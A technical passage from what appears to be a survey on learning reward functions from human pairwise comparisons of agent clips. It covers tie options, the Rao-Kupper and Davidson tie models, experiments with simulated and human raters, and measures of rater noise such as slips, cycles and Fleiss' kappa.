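Forced choice also gives data that are easy to analyse, because every answer fits directly into the Bradley-Terry model or Thurstone's law. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* advises users of its software not to offer a "no preference" option, because the software cannot model ties. Rahul and colleagues also used an analysis that allows only two outcomes, so they split their ties evenly.

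The objection to forced choice is that the data look simple only because the guesses are hidden in them, and people don't guess evenly. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) sets out a theory of what happens when someone is undecided.

As in Thurstone's law, each of the two things produces a fluctuating impression. Let $D$ be the strength of the second impression minus the strength of the first. The observer has two cut-offs, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and

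- judges the first to be stronger if $D < \delta_1$
- judges the second to be stronger if $D > \delta_2$
- is undecided if $D$ lies in between.

The response format matters only after that. An undecided observer reports the indecision when there are three buttons, but under forced choice answers "first" or "second" according to some guessing habit. The full model also allows for slips, such as pressing the wrong key.

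Forced choice can't distinguish a rater who tends to guess the first clip when undecided from one who is never undecided but has an off-centre cut-off. Suppose that two clips are exactly equal, that each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1, and that the first rater's cut-offs are at −1 and 1. This rater will favour the first clip 24% of the time, favour the second 24% of the time and be undecided for the remaining 52%. If the rater picks the first clip in 70% of guesses, it will win 60% of the forced choices. A second rater with a single cut-off at 0.37 instead of 0 would also choose the first clip 60% of the time. With an "equal" button, the first rater's answers would be 24% first clip, 52% equal and 24% second clip, while the second rater's would be 60%, 0% and 40%.

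Designers usually show each clip first, or on the left, in about half the queries, so that any habit of favouring one position cancels out. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana object to pooling results from the two orders, because order affects judgements in many of the senses psychologists have studied. Raters may also have habits unrelated to order. If a rater in doubt tends to pick the robot that moves more, swapping the clips won't cancel that habit, and the reward model will learn to reward movement.

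They also point out a contradiction in the usual theory of forced choice. The theory assumes that any perceived difference, however slight, is enough for a decision, which implies that nobody would ever say two things look the same. But people do say this when an experiment asks them "same or different?", and researchers who use forced choice tell observers to guess when they are unsure. García-Pérez (2014), in *Does time ever fly or slow down?*, applies the same reasoning to judgements of duration and calls the range of differences too small to notice the "indifference region".

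García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana then compared the formats in simulation. They drew 2,000 sets of true values for the cut-offs and other quantities, generated 880 answers for each set in each format, and estimated the true values from those answers. The three-answer format gave the most accurate estimates, followed by "same or different" and then forced choice. Under forced choice, the estimates of the cut-offs were very poor because many combinations of cut-offs and guessing habits fit the answers equally well.

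These results assume that guesses carry no information, which supporters of forced choice would reject. When a simulated observer was undecided, its guess depended only on habit and never on the stimuli, as in the 50% column of the example with 100 pairs. The simulations show how much worse forced choice performs under this assumption, but they can't show whether the assumption holds for people. If the 65% estimate from the dot experiment is roughly right, it doesn't always hold.

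Properly analysing data with three possible answers takes special software. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana have published theirs, so convenience is now a weaker argument for forced choice.

### Two identical samples

A tie button is useful only if people press it when they have no preference. Food researchers test whether people do this by giving them two identical samples without saying so, asking which they prefer, and offering "no preference" as an answer. They call the two samples a placebo pair, by analogy with medical trials.

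Most consumers reported a preference between identical foods in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues, 2014) reports that usually about 20–35% of people answer "no preference" to such a placebo pair, so roughly two thirds to four fifths state a preference. An earlier cross-cultural study of more than 2,000 consumers (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) is titled *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*.

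The usual explanation is that people infer from the test what answer is wanted. If someone hands you two cups and asks which you prefer, they seem to think the cups differ. Xia and colleagues changed the instructions to reverse this hint, and 80–90% of the sample then remained. Such a large change from a few words of instruction suggests that most of the false preferences came from how people understood the task.

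A false preference isn't always a mistake of judgement, since one sip can taste different from the next. But false preferences make a low tie rate poor evidence that people can tell two things apart. The dot experiment shows the same problem. When one pattern had 302 dots and the other 300, people pressed "not sure" only 14% of the time, and their remaining answers were right 52.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

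Food researchers deal with this in two ways. The first, described by Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) in *Paired Preference Tests*, is to use the placebo pair to find people who avoid "no preference" and exclude their answers. With ordinary instructions, that would remove most of the sample. The second is to treat answers to identical samples as a baseline. If 35% of people prefer each of two identical crisps and 30% have no preference, a company should compare the results for its new recipe with those figures instead of expecting everyone to answer "no preference" when the recipes taste alike. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, note that the baseline can depend on the type of product. They also found that an earlier statistical test produced too many false positives unless the baseline came from a very large sample.

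### From dots and drinks to agents

None of these experiments trained an agent, so their results carry over only as far as the tasks are alike.

The taste test results probably apply fairly well to clip comparisons, because "Which clip is better?" contains the same hint as "Which cup do you prefer?" A designer who adds a tie button without comment should expect raters to underuse it. Christiano and colleagues warned their raters to expect many ties in the pendulum task, and the result from Xia and colleagues suggests that such warnings matter. A designer can check whether raters use the button by occasionally including a pair with no meaningful difference. The two video clips can't be exact copies, since a rater would notice two robots moving in perfect unison.

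People do seem to use the tie button sensibly in at least one AI setting. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Ties made up 11.4% of the votes for a typical pair of models but 21.1% when the two models were almost equally popular. Ties can be a minority even for closely matched models because two models that win equally often can still give very different answers to any one question.

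The argument that guesses are informative applies less reliably to clips of agents. Guesses may still be informative when the clips differ slightly in one visible respect, such as the height of a hop, just as they are when one display has a few extra dots. If the important difference is invisible, as contact force is in a video, guesses can't contain any information about it. When a rater compares a fast car with a careful one, both qualities are clearly visible, so a forced answer doesn't reveal a faint perception of which clip is better. It may reflect how the rater weighs speed against safety, or just a momentary whim. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also objects on moral grounds that forced choice records conflicted and confident answers identically, although a designer may have good reason to give conflicted answers less authority.

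The dot experiment also differs from robot training in the number of answers. It collected more than 460 at each level of difficulty in each format, so even slightly informative guesses were useful when combined. A designer who trains a robot with 700 answers usually gets one answer per pair, and the reward model has to pool answers from similar pairs. Few of those pairs will be relevant to any particular small difference, which favours the tie button unless guesses are fairly good. Forced choice looks better when there are many thousands of answers about similar behaviour.

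*Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* points out that when several raters judge the same pair, a tie button also separates pairs that seem alike from pairs that people disagree about. Under forced choice, a 50–50 split could mean that all the raters were guessing, or that half strongly preferred one clip and half strongly preferred the other. A designer can ignore the first kind of pair, but the second shows that no single reward function will satisfy everyone.

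Training raters with a quiz is harder to apply to agent behavior. Rahul and colleagues could write a quiz because the less compressed version was the right answer by definition. For a backflip, the designer would have to choose the right answers, so the quiz would teach raters the designer's taste. If a designer uses a quiz anyway, "tie" should earn full marks on some pairs so that raters don't learn to guess.

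Researchers can also ask in two steps. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, had 90 consumers taste pairs of crisps and fruit drinks that differed slightly in salt or sugar. In two of the three procedures, people first said whether they had a preference. Those who had one then named the sample they preferred, and the rest took a test of whether they could tell the samples apart. Some passed and some failed, so "no preference" covered both people who noticed a difference but didn't care about it and people who noticed none, although a few may have passed by luck. People answered inconsistently across procedures, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one person's tie.

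After a rater calls two agent clips equal, the follow-up could be "If you had to choose, which one?" The designer would then have both the tie and the guess, and could check whether the guesses predict anything before deciding whether to train on them.

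## How a tie becomes a training signal

When a rater answers "tie", the designer can discard the pair or, as Christiano and colleagues did, keep the Bradley-Terry formula and count the tie as half a choice for each clip. The designer can also fit the answers with a formula that gives ties their own probability. This decision can affect a lot of data. In the eight sets of human answers about simulated robots that Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) used in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, between 22% and 40% of the pairs were ties.

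### Half a choice for each clip

Write $d = R_A - R_B$ for the gap between the two predicted reward sums, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a probability of $\sigma(d)$ and B a probability of $\sigma(-d)$. With half a choice for each, the loss for a tie is

$$L(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d) = \log\left(e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2}\right)$$

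The slope of the loss is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is negative when $d$ is below zero and positive when $d$ is above it, so the loss has a single minimum, at equal scores. The minimum is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, rather than zero because the formula has no "tie" outcome to which it could assign a high probability. This does not affect fitting, which depends only on the slope.

For small gaps the loss is close to $0.69 + d^2/8$, so it works much like a penalty on the squared gap. For large gaps the slope levels off at one half, which limits the effect of a tie that a rater clicked by mistake.

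If a rater who sees no difference between A and B is forced to choose and guesses at random, half the guesses push the scores towards A and half towards B. On average, this has exactly the same effect as a half-and-half label, but the label avoids the random variation in the guesses.

But it also removes information. Suppose ten raters judge the same pair. If all ten answer "tie", the total loss is $10\,L(d)$. If five choose A and five choose B, the total is

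$$-5\log\sigma(d) - 5\log\sigma(-d) = 10\,L(d)$$

The two totals are equal for every value of $d$, so fitting with this loss can't distinguish the two cases. In one, the clips may show two hops that nobody can tell apart, and in the other, a fast car and a careful car that raters disagree about. Similarly, four votes for A, four ties and two votes for B give the same total loss as six votes for A and four for B. A designer who cares about disagreement has to keep the original answers, because the labels don't record it.

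The label can also merge ties with other answers. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing queries efficiently, uses it for pairs it calls "incomparable".

### Giving ties a probability of their own

The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added ties to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they reasoned that a judge's senses may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference. In their model the rater perceives the gap $d$ plus a random error, and declares a tie if the result lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This gives

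$$P(A) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + \theta e^{R_B}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{R_B}}{e^{R_B} + \theta e^{R_A}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2 - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

where $\theta = e^{\delta}$. The idea is the same as in the indecision model of García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, with the two cut-offs placed symmetrically and a logistic curve for the errors.

Roboticists arrived at the same formula through a different source. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, wanted people to be able to answer "About Equal" when a robot showed them two movements. They built on a 1977 paper by K. Krishnan about thresholds of indifference and wrote

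$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\delta + R_B - R_A)}, \qquad P(\text{About Equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{R_A}$ gives $e^{R_A}/(e^{R_A} + e^{\delta}e^{R_B})$. This is the Rao-Kupper formula with $\theta = e^{\delta}$, and the tie probabilities also match because $e^{2\delta} = \theta^2$. When $\delta = 0$, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

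Bıyık and colleagues used a threshold of 1 in their simulations. With that threshold, if the scores are equal, each clip wins with probability $1/(1+e)$, or 0.27, which leaves 0.46 for a tie. If A scores 2 higher than B, A wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, and B with probability $1/(1+e^{3})$, or 0.05, which leaves 0.22 for a tie.

In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed a different extension. He started from a principle of Luce's, according to which the odds of choosing A over B should be $e^{R_A}/e^{R_B}$. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. When A leads by 2, the odds should be $e^2$, about 7.4, but the model makes them about 15. Davidson kept the odds fixed and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

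$$P(A) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B} + 2\nu\, e^{(R_A+R_B)/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

Here $\nu$ controls how common ties are. The table compares the two models with the Rao-Kupper threshold set to 1 and $\nu$ set to 0.86, which gives both models the same tie rate when scores are equal.

| A's lead | Rao-Kupper: A / B / tie | Davidson: A / B / tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 / 0.27 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.27 / 0.46 |
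| 1 | 0.50 / 0.12 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.15 / 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.73 / 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.57 / 0.08 / 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.95 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.01 / 0.19 |

Because of the random error, the chance that the rater picks A rises gradually as A's lead grows. When the lead equals the threshold, the rater picks A only half the time.

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models differ most when one clip is much better than the other. Rao-Kupper predicts few ties for such pairs, which makes sense if raters tie only because they can't see a difference. Davidson predicts more ties, which may suit raters who also click "tie" when they are torn or not paying attention. To check which model fits better, a designer can group pairs by their predicted score gap and count the ties in each group, preferably using answers held out from the fit.

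The designer must also set the tie parameter. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good items tie half the time, which requires $\theta = 3$ (a threshold of about 1.1) or $\nu = 1$. Copying a value from another paper is risky because notation varies. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) uses a single parameter in place of Chen and colleagues' $2\nu$, so a value of 1 there means that equally good items tie only a third of the time. That paper learns the parameter from the data rather than assuming a tie rate. For the Rao-Kupper model, it sets $\theta = 1 + e^{\alpha}$ and fits $\alpha$, which keeps $\theta$ above 1.

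### What a tie does to the scores

With the threshold fixed, the Rao-Kupper probability of a tie is a constant times $P(A)\,P(B)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so one tie has the same effect on the scores as two answers, one for A and one for B. Davidson's model uses the square root of the product, which halves this effect, so a tie counts as half an answer for each clip.

The table shows how strongly each answer changes the gap $d$ in training, measured by the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to $d$. A positive slope means the answer increases A's lead, and a negative slope means it reduces it. The last two columns give the values when A already leads by 2, with the same parameters as before.

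| Model | Push from "A is better" | Push from "tie" | "A", lead of 2 | "Tie", lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, half-and-half | $\sigma(-d)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} - \sigma(d)$ | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| Rao-Kupper | $\sigma(\delta - d)$ | $\sigma(\delta - d) - \sigma(\delta + d)$ | 0.27 | −0.68 |
| Davidson | $P(B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(B) - P(A)\right]$ | 0.26 | −0.24 |

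In all three models, a tie pulls the two scores together unless they are already equal. The pull is strongest in the Rao-Kupper model, where it approaches 1 as the gap between the scores grows, but it never exceeds one half in the other two.

These formulas also show that modelling ties doesn't fully solve the problem of split votes. With $\nu$ fixed, Davidson's model learns the same scores from ten ties as from five votes each way. The Rao-Kupper model pulls the scores together twice as strongly after ten ties, but the best fit still gives the clips equal scores in both cases. The models do add a prediction that a designer can check. With a threshold of 1, equal clips should tie about 46% of the time, so a pair that gets five votes each way and no ties is worth investigating.

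Allowing ties also changes what a decisive answer means. A rater who could have answered "tie" but chose A must have perceived a difference larger than the threshold, which is stronger evidence than a forced choice. The Rao-Kupper model therefore subtracts the threshold $\delta$ from the winner's lead $d$ in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, giving $-\log\sigma(d - \delta)$. At equal scores, the Bradley-Terry push towards the winner is 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the Rao-Kupper push is 0.73 at equal scores and falls to 0.5 only once the winner leads by 1. Machine learning researchers call such a required lead a margin. Chen and colleagues point out that an existing method for training language models, which subtracts a fixed offset, has the same loss on decisive pairs.

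The same margin would be a mistake with forced choice, where some of the decisive answers are guesses. If 73 of 100 raters choose A and 27 choose B, the Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 1. Adding a fixed margin of 1 raises the gap to about 1.6, even though the raters had no option to answer "equal".

### How each treatment changes the size of reward differences

Discarding ties and splitting them both distort the learned gaps, in opposite directions. Suppose raters behave exactly as the Rao-Kupper model predicts, with a threshold of 1, and many of them judge each pair. A Bradley-Terry fit would then settle at these values:

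| True gap | Learned gap, ties discarded | Learned gap, ties split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 5.98 | 4.57 |

Discarding ties exaggerates the gaps because it removes the close calls. At a true gap of 2, about 94% of the remaining answers favour A, which implies a gap larger than 2. Splitting the ties moves the votes closer to 50–50 and shrinks the gaps. Both distortions are proportionally largest for small gaps. A gap of 0.5 grows by 45% if ties are discarded and shrinks by 21% if they are split, while a gap of 5 grows by 20% or shrinks by 9%.

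Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give the exact formula for the shrinkage. They derived it for forced choice with random guesses, which has the same average effect as splitting:

$$d_{\text{learned}} = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-d}}$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to $d$, and its size never exceeds $\log\left[(1+\theta^2)/(2\theta)\right]$, which is 0.43 for a threshold of 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose solving this equation during training to undo the shrinkage, which in effect applies a margin that varies with the current gap. For the forced-choice pair with 73 votes against 27, the correction gives a gap of 1.24, between the uncorrected 1 and the 1.6 from a fixed margin. It is right only if the designer has the right threshold, which can't be estimated from forced-choice data.

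If raters instead follow Davidson's model, discarding ties introduces no distortion at all, because the odds among the decisive answers are already those of the Bradley-Terry model. Splitting is also harmless in one case. When equal clips tie half the time ($\nu = 1$), adding half the ties to A's wins gives

$$P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(d/2)$$

Every learned reward gap is then exactly half the true gap, and halving all the rewards doesn't change the best policy. So bias alone doesn't show which treatment a designer should use. The right choice depends on why raters tie, and a designer with only a few hundred answers may not be able to tell the two models apart.

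### Why ties alone are not enough

Suppose every answer in a data set is a tie. A reward function that gives every step the same number assigns equal totals to any two clips of equal length, so the gap between the totals is zero for every pair. The loss for a tie is lowest when the gap is zero, both with half-and-half labels and in the two models with a tie outcome. A constant reward therefore fits the data perfectly, but it can't teach the agent to hop or drive. Learning the threshold as well makes the problem worse, because the best fit to a data set of ties is an infinitely high threshold, and any reward function would fit equally well with it.

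Ties become useful once there are some decisive answers to go with them. Suppose the reward for a car is $a$ times the distance it covers plus $b$ times the space it leaves a cyclist, both in metres. In clip A the car covers 40 metres and leaves 1 metre of space. In clip B it covers 30 metres and leaves 2. If the two are exactly equal in value, then

$$40a + b = 30a + 2b, \quad\text{so}\quad b = 10a$$

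This tie reveals the rater's exchange rate, 10 metres of progress for each metre of space, but not whether either is good. The weights could be 1 and 10, −1 and −10, or both zero. One decisive answer about two clips that differ only in distance would settle that. Choosing A instead would have shown only that $b$ is less than $10a$, which doesn't determine the exchange rate. So for a reward with known features, a tie can contain more information than a choice.

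Real ties are less precise because a rater with an indifference threshold also calls nearly equal clips a tie. The answer then gives a range for $b$ around $10a$, which widens as the threshold rises. The calculation also assumes that the rater weighed the two features and found them balanced.

### Tests with simulated raters

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether "About Equal" answers help a robot learn, using an abstract control problem and three simulated tasks: driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. In each, the reward was a weighted sum of a few features, and the system updated its estimate of the weights after every answer. They simulated 100 people with different weights, who answered according to the formula above with a threshold of 1.

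Simulated people with the "About Equal" option gave fewer wrong answers, and the system learned faster from them. The option might have helped only by preventing bad guesses, so the researchers also tested whether the ties themselves were informative. They gave every simulated person the option, and the system either learned from the "About Equal" answers or ignored them. Using these answers improved learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks and made very little difference in the abstract one. The result held for both methods of selecting queries.

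The system in those tests knew the threshold exactly. In another test, each simulated person had a threshold between 0 and 2, and the system had to estimate it along with the weights. It learned more slowly than when it knew the threshold, but still faster than it did from forced choice.

The simulated people answered according to the same formula that the system used to interpret their answers, which is the best possible case for modelling ties. The paper's studies with real people used forced choice, so they provide no evidence about how the formula handles ties from real people.

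*Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses neural network reward models instead of known features. It keeps the usual cross-entropy loss for decisive answers and adds a second loss for ties, the squared difference between the two clips' predicted rewards, usually weighted by 0.05. The slope of this weighted loss is smaller than that of the half-and-half loss when the gap between the rewards is small, but it keeps growing with the gap and eventually becomes larger. For a single tie at a gap of 10, the weighted slope is 1, twice the upper limit for the half-and-half loss.

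The simulated rater came from B-Pref, a benchmark that imitates human flaws. The rater declared a tie when the true rewards of two clips differed by less than a tenth of the agent's average reward over a clip of that length. This threshold rises as the agent improves. If the agent averages 500 points in a run of 1,000 steps, two 50-step clips tie when they differ by less than 2.5 points.

The researchers added their method to four existing training methods on ten simulated tasks, with 200 to 1,000 queries each. Average performance rose in all 40 comparisons. The average gain was 27%, excluding two tasks with extreme results. Each average comes from only five training runs, and some gains are much smaller than the variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement in every comparison.

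The largest improvements came from tasks in which decisive answers were rare. In one, the agent has to move a ball to a target, and fewer than 5% of the answers were decisive. The four original methods scored about 1 point, the versions that learned from ties scored between 165 and 718, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 897. The paper reports that learning from ties improved scores on this task by an average of about 40,000%, but the percentage is that large mostly because the original scores were close to zero.

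Ties probably helped so much here because most clips showed the ball nowhere near the target. These failures all deserve the same reward, but a network trained on only a few decisive answers will score them differently, more or less at random, and the agent will then learn to repeat whichever failure scores highest. Training on ties reduces these false differences. A person might have given fewer ties, though, because someone watching the ball would probably prefer the clip in which it got closer to the target, just as the human raters in Enduro preferred clips in which the car got closer to overtaking. That preference would have been more useful than a tie.

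*Multi-Type Preference Learning* also reports that agents learned less from ties alone than from decisive answers alone, as the constant-reward argument would suggest. Raising the weight on ties from 0.05 to 1 slightly reduced performance. The paper describes earlier methods as largely ignoring ties, so its results support using ties over ignoring them, but they don't show that the squared difference works better than half-and-half labels.

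### Tests with human ties

Rajaram and colleagues used comparisons that other researchers had collected from human experts, who judged 100-step clips of simulated robots by set criteria. Each dataset contained 100 or 500 pairs of clips. Rajaram and colleagues trained agents with and without the tied pairs, using four methods and eight training runs per result. The agents learned from a fixed collection of recordings and never generated new behaviour for raters to judge.

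Two of the methods show the range of results. The Preference Transformer fits a reward model with a loss based on the Bradley-Terry formula. SARA, the researchers' own method, doesn't use that formula. It sorts clips into a preferred and a non-preferred group, learns what distinguishes them, and rewards behaviour that resembles the preferred group. When a pair is tied, SARA puts both clips in both groups. The table gives normalized scores, where higher is better.

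| Task | Ties in the data | Preference Transformer (with ties / without) | SARA (with ties / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed-quality recordings | 38% | 74.5 / 86.7 | 84.7 / 84.4 |
| Hopper, partly expert recordings | 28% | 89.6 / 59.9 | 80.5 / 80.9 |
| Walker, mixed-quality recordings | 23% | 74.4 / 75.1 | 78.2 / 78.2 |
| Walker, partly expert recordings | 24% | 109.7 / 110.1 | 108.4 / 108.9 |
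| Kitchen, partial | 22% | 59.5 / 61.6 | 64.8 / 63.8 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 24% | 53.3 / 50.7 | 50.5 / 51.8 |

The two large differences, both for the Preference Transformer on the hopping robot, have opposite signs. Their scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 46 for the score of 59.9, so either difference could be due to chance. Across the four methods and these six tasks, agents did better with ties in 8 comparisons, better without them in 15, and equally well in one. On two other tasks, in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, removing ties never changed the score by more than 3 points.

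SARA's design explains why ties had no effect on it. A clip that appears in both groups can't help to distinguish them, so dropping ties loses little information. The other three methods might have gained something from ties, but there is no sign that they consistently did.

In language-model training, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) reports that mixing in some ties improved the reward model. Chen and colleagues got better results from ties when they modelled them as a separate outcome.

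The gap between the simulated and human results has at least two plausible explanations. A simulated rater's tie means that the true rewards are close, but some of the experts' ties may have come from conflicting merits or a poor view, and training the reward model to score those clips similarly would teach it something false. Decisive answers were also much more common in the human data, where at least 60% of the pairs in every set had a winner, compared with under 5% in the task with the ball, so the reward models depended less on ties. If the second explanation is right, ties should matter most early in training, when nearly every clip shows a failure and decisive answers are scarce.

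## How noisy and inconsistent human comparisons are

Human raters' answers can go wrong in more ways than those of a simulated rater, which makes only the mistakes programmed into it. A fix for one problem may not help with another.

| Problem | Example | How to measure it | Effect of more answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | A rater sees which robot hopped better but presses the wrong key | Include some pairs with an obvious winner | Slips average out |
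| Errors on close pairs | One robot hops a centimetre higher, and the rater picks the other | Compare accuracy at different gaps in value | Errors average out |
| Systematic bias | A rater favours the clip on the left, or whichever robot moves more | Swap the clips, or look for a pattern in the wrong answers | The bias stays |
| Disagreement between raters | One rater puts speed first and another puts safety first | Show the same pair to several raters | The average becomes clearer, but it may suit nobody |
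| Cycles | A rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | Ask about all three pairs | Chance cycles fade, real ones stay |

Two raters can disagree without either making an error if, for example, they weigh speed and safety differently. Even a single rater's errors are hard to identify, because nobody can directly check what the rater values. Researchers usually compare answers with the benchmark reward, the score that the task's designers wrote. A mismatch may mean that the rater made a mistake or that the rater wanted something the benchmark doesn't reward.

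### Slips

In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. Half of those answers will be right by luck, so this amounts to a 5% error rate on obvious pairs. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, their version of the Bradley-Terry formula was

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(R_A - R_B) + 0.05$$

which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

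The correction matters most when a rater presses the wrong key on an easy pair. Suppose the reward model scores clip A 5 points above clip B, and the rater chooses B by accident. The ordinary formula gives B a 0.7% chance of being chosen, so this answer pulls the two scores together with a strength of 0.99. A correct answer would have pushed them apart with a strength of 0.007, so it takes about 150 correct answers to cancel the mistake. With the correction, the mistake pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.11.

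Ignoring slips also makes the learned reward gaps too small. If many raters behave exactly as the 2017 formula describes, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit estimates a true gap of 0.5 as 0.45, 2 as 1.68 and 5 as 2.82. Slips mostly shrink large gaps, while splitting ties has its largest proportional effect on small ones.

The 10% was an assumption, and other raters may be more or less careful. Pairs with an obvious winner give a rough estimate of the error rate. If raters get 3 of 100 such pairs wrong, the true rate could be anything from under 1% to over 8%.

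### Errors on close pairs

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts more errors on pairs that are close in quality. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested whether people follow this pattern. Raters watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the clip that better met a written instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. They judged 60 pairs at each level of difference in the benchmark reward. Their answers matched the benchmark less often as the difference shrank.

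The paper's authors did the rating themselves and knew the tasks well, so contractors would probably make more errors. Sixty pairs give only a rough match rate for each level. If the true rate is 75%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 64% to 86%.

Some of the mismatches may come from differences between the instructions and the benchmark rather than from rater error. For the two-legged walker, the instructions put standing upright first and used speed to break ties, while the benchmark combines posture and speed into one number. A rater who follows the instructions will therefore sometimes contradict the benchmark, as with the ranked lists of 2017.

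Plotting accuracy against the gap can also separate errors of perception on close pairs from slips. The errors of perception should disappear as the gap grows, so accuracy should level off at 100% minus the rate of wrong answers from slips. If it levels off much lower, the raters may have misunderstood the question or may disagree with the benchmark about what matters.

### Repeated queries, order and cycles

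Repeating a query measures consistency without any need for a right answer. If a rater chooses clip A with probability $p$ each time, and doesn't remember the earlier answer, the two answers will match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A rater who picks the same clip from a pair 85% of the time will give the same answer only about 75% of the time when shown the pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a similar rate, 73.9%, when raters with strong preferences between text answers compared them again three days later.

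Showing each pair of clips twice, with their positions swapped the second time, can reveal whether a rater favors one side. Repeating the pair without swapping would miss this bias, because a rater who always presses "left" would give the same answer both times. For example, if a designer shows 100 pairs in both orders, a rater might pick the same clip twice in 80 of them and the same side twice in the other 20. Random errors would split those 20 into about 10 "left, left" and 10 "right, right". If the split is 17 to 3, the rater almost certainly favors the left.

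Cycles need more care, because chance alone produces many of them. Someone who flips a coin for each of three pairs will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Even a rater with a perfectly consistent scale of values will produce some. Suppose a rater prefers clip A to clip B 70% of the time, and B to C equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A will then beat C 84% of the time, and about 15% of such triples will contain a cycle. Half of those cycles will run in each direction (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse). A designer should suspect a real cycle only if one direction keeps coming up when the rater judges the same three clips again.

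A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle when each rater's own ranking is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three clips A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Combining answers from different people can therefore create an inconsistency that rater training will not remove.

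Measurements of repeats, order effects and cycles are hard to find for clips of agents, but a designer can collect them by reserving a small part of the query budget. In a batch of 1,000 queries, for example, repeating 50 with the sides swapped would give a rough check on both consistency and side bias.

### Fleiss' kappa

Agreement between raters is easier to measure, but the raw percentage of matching answers can be misleading. If nearly every answer is "equal", two raters will usually match even if neither looks at the clips. Fleiss' kappa, introduced in 1971, corrects for agreement expected by chance.

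Suppose $n$ raters judge each pair of clips, and $n_{ij}$ of them give answer $j$ to pair $i$. The chance that two different raters, picked at random, gave the same answer to that pair is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

If 30 of 50 raters choose the first clip, 10 choose the second, 8 answer "equal" and 2 can't tell, this comes to 0.42. Let $\bar P$ be the average of $P_i$ over all the pairs of clips, and let $p_j$ be the overall share of answers that are of type $j$. Two people who answered at random with those shares would match with probability $P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

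$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, suppose 35% of answers favour the first clip, 35% favour the second, 20% are "equal" and 10% are "can't tell". Two raters would then agree by chance about 30% of the time. With a kappa of 0.1 they would agree 37% of the time, and with a kappa of 0.45, 61%.

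Kappa counts a mismatch between "first" and "equal" as much as one between "first" and "second". It also depends on which pairs the raters see. If every pair contains two equally good clips and raters have to pick one, kappa will be near zero however careful they are. Since kappa only measures agreement between raters, a bias they all share will raise it.

### Fifty raters for every pair

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports detailed measurements of a crowd judging clips. The Apple researchers trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, and gathered about 280,000 answers from 2,033 people in 46 countries.

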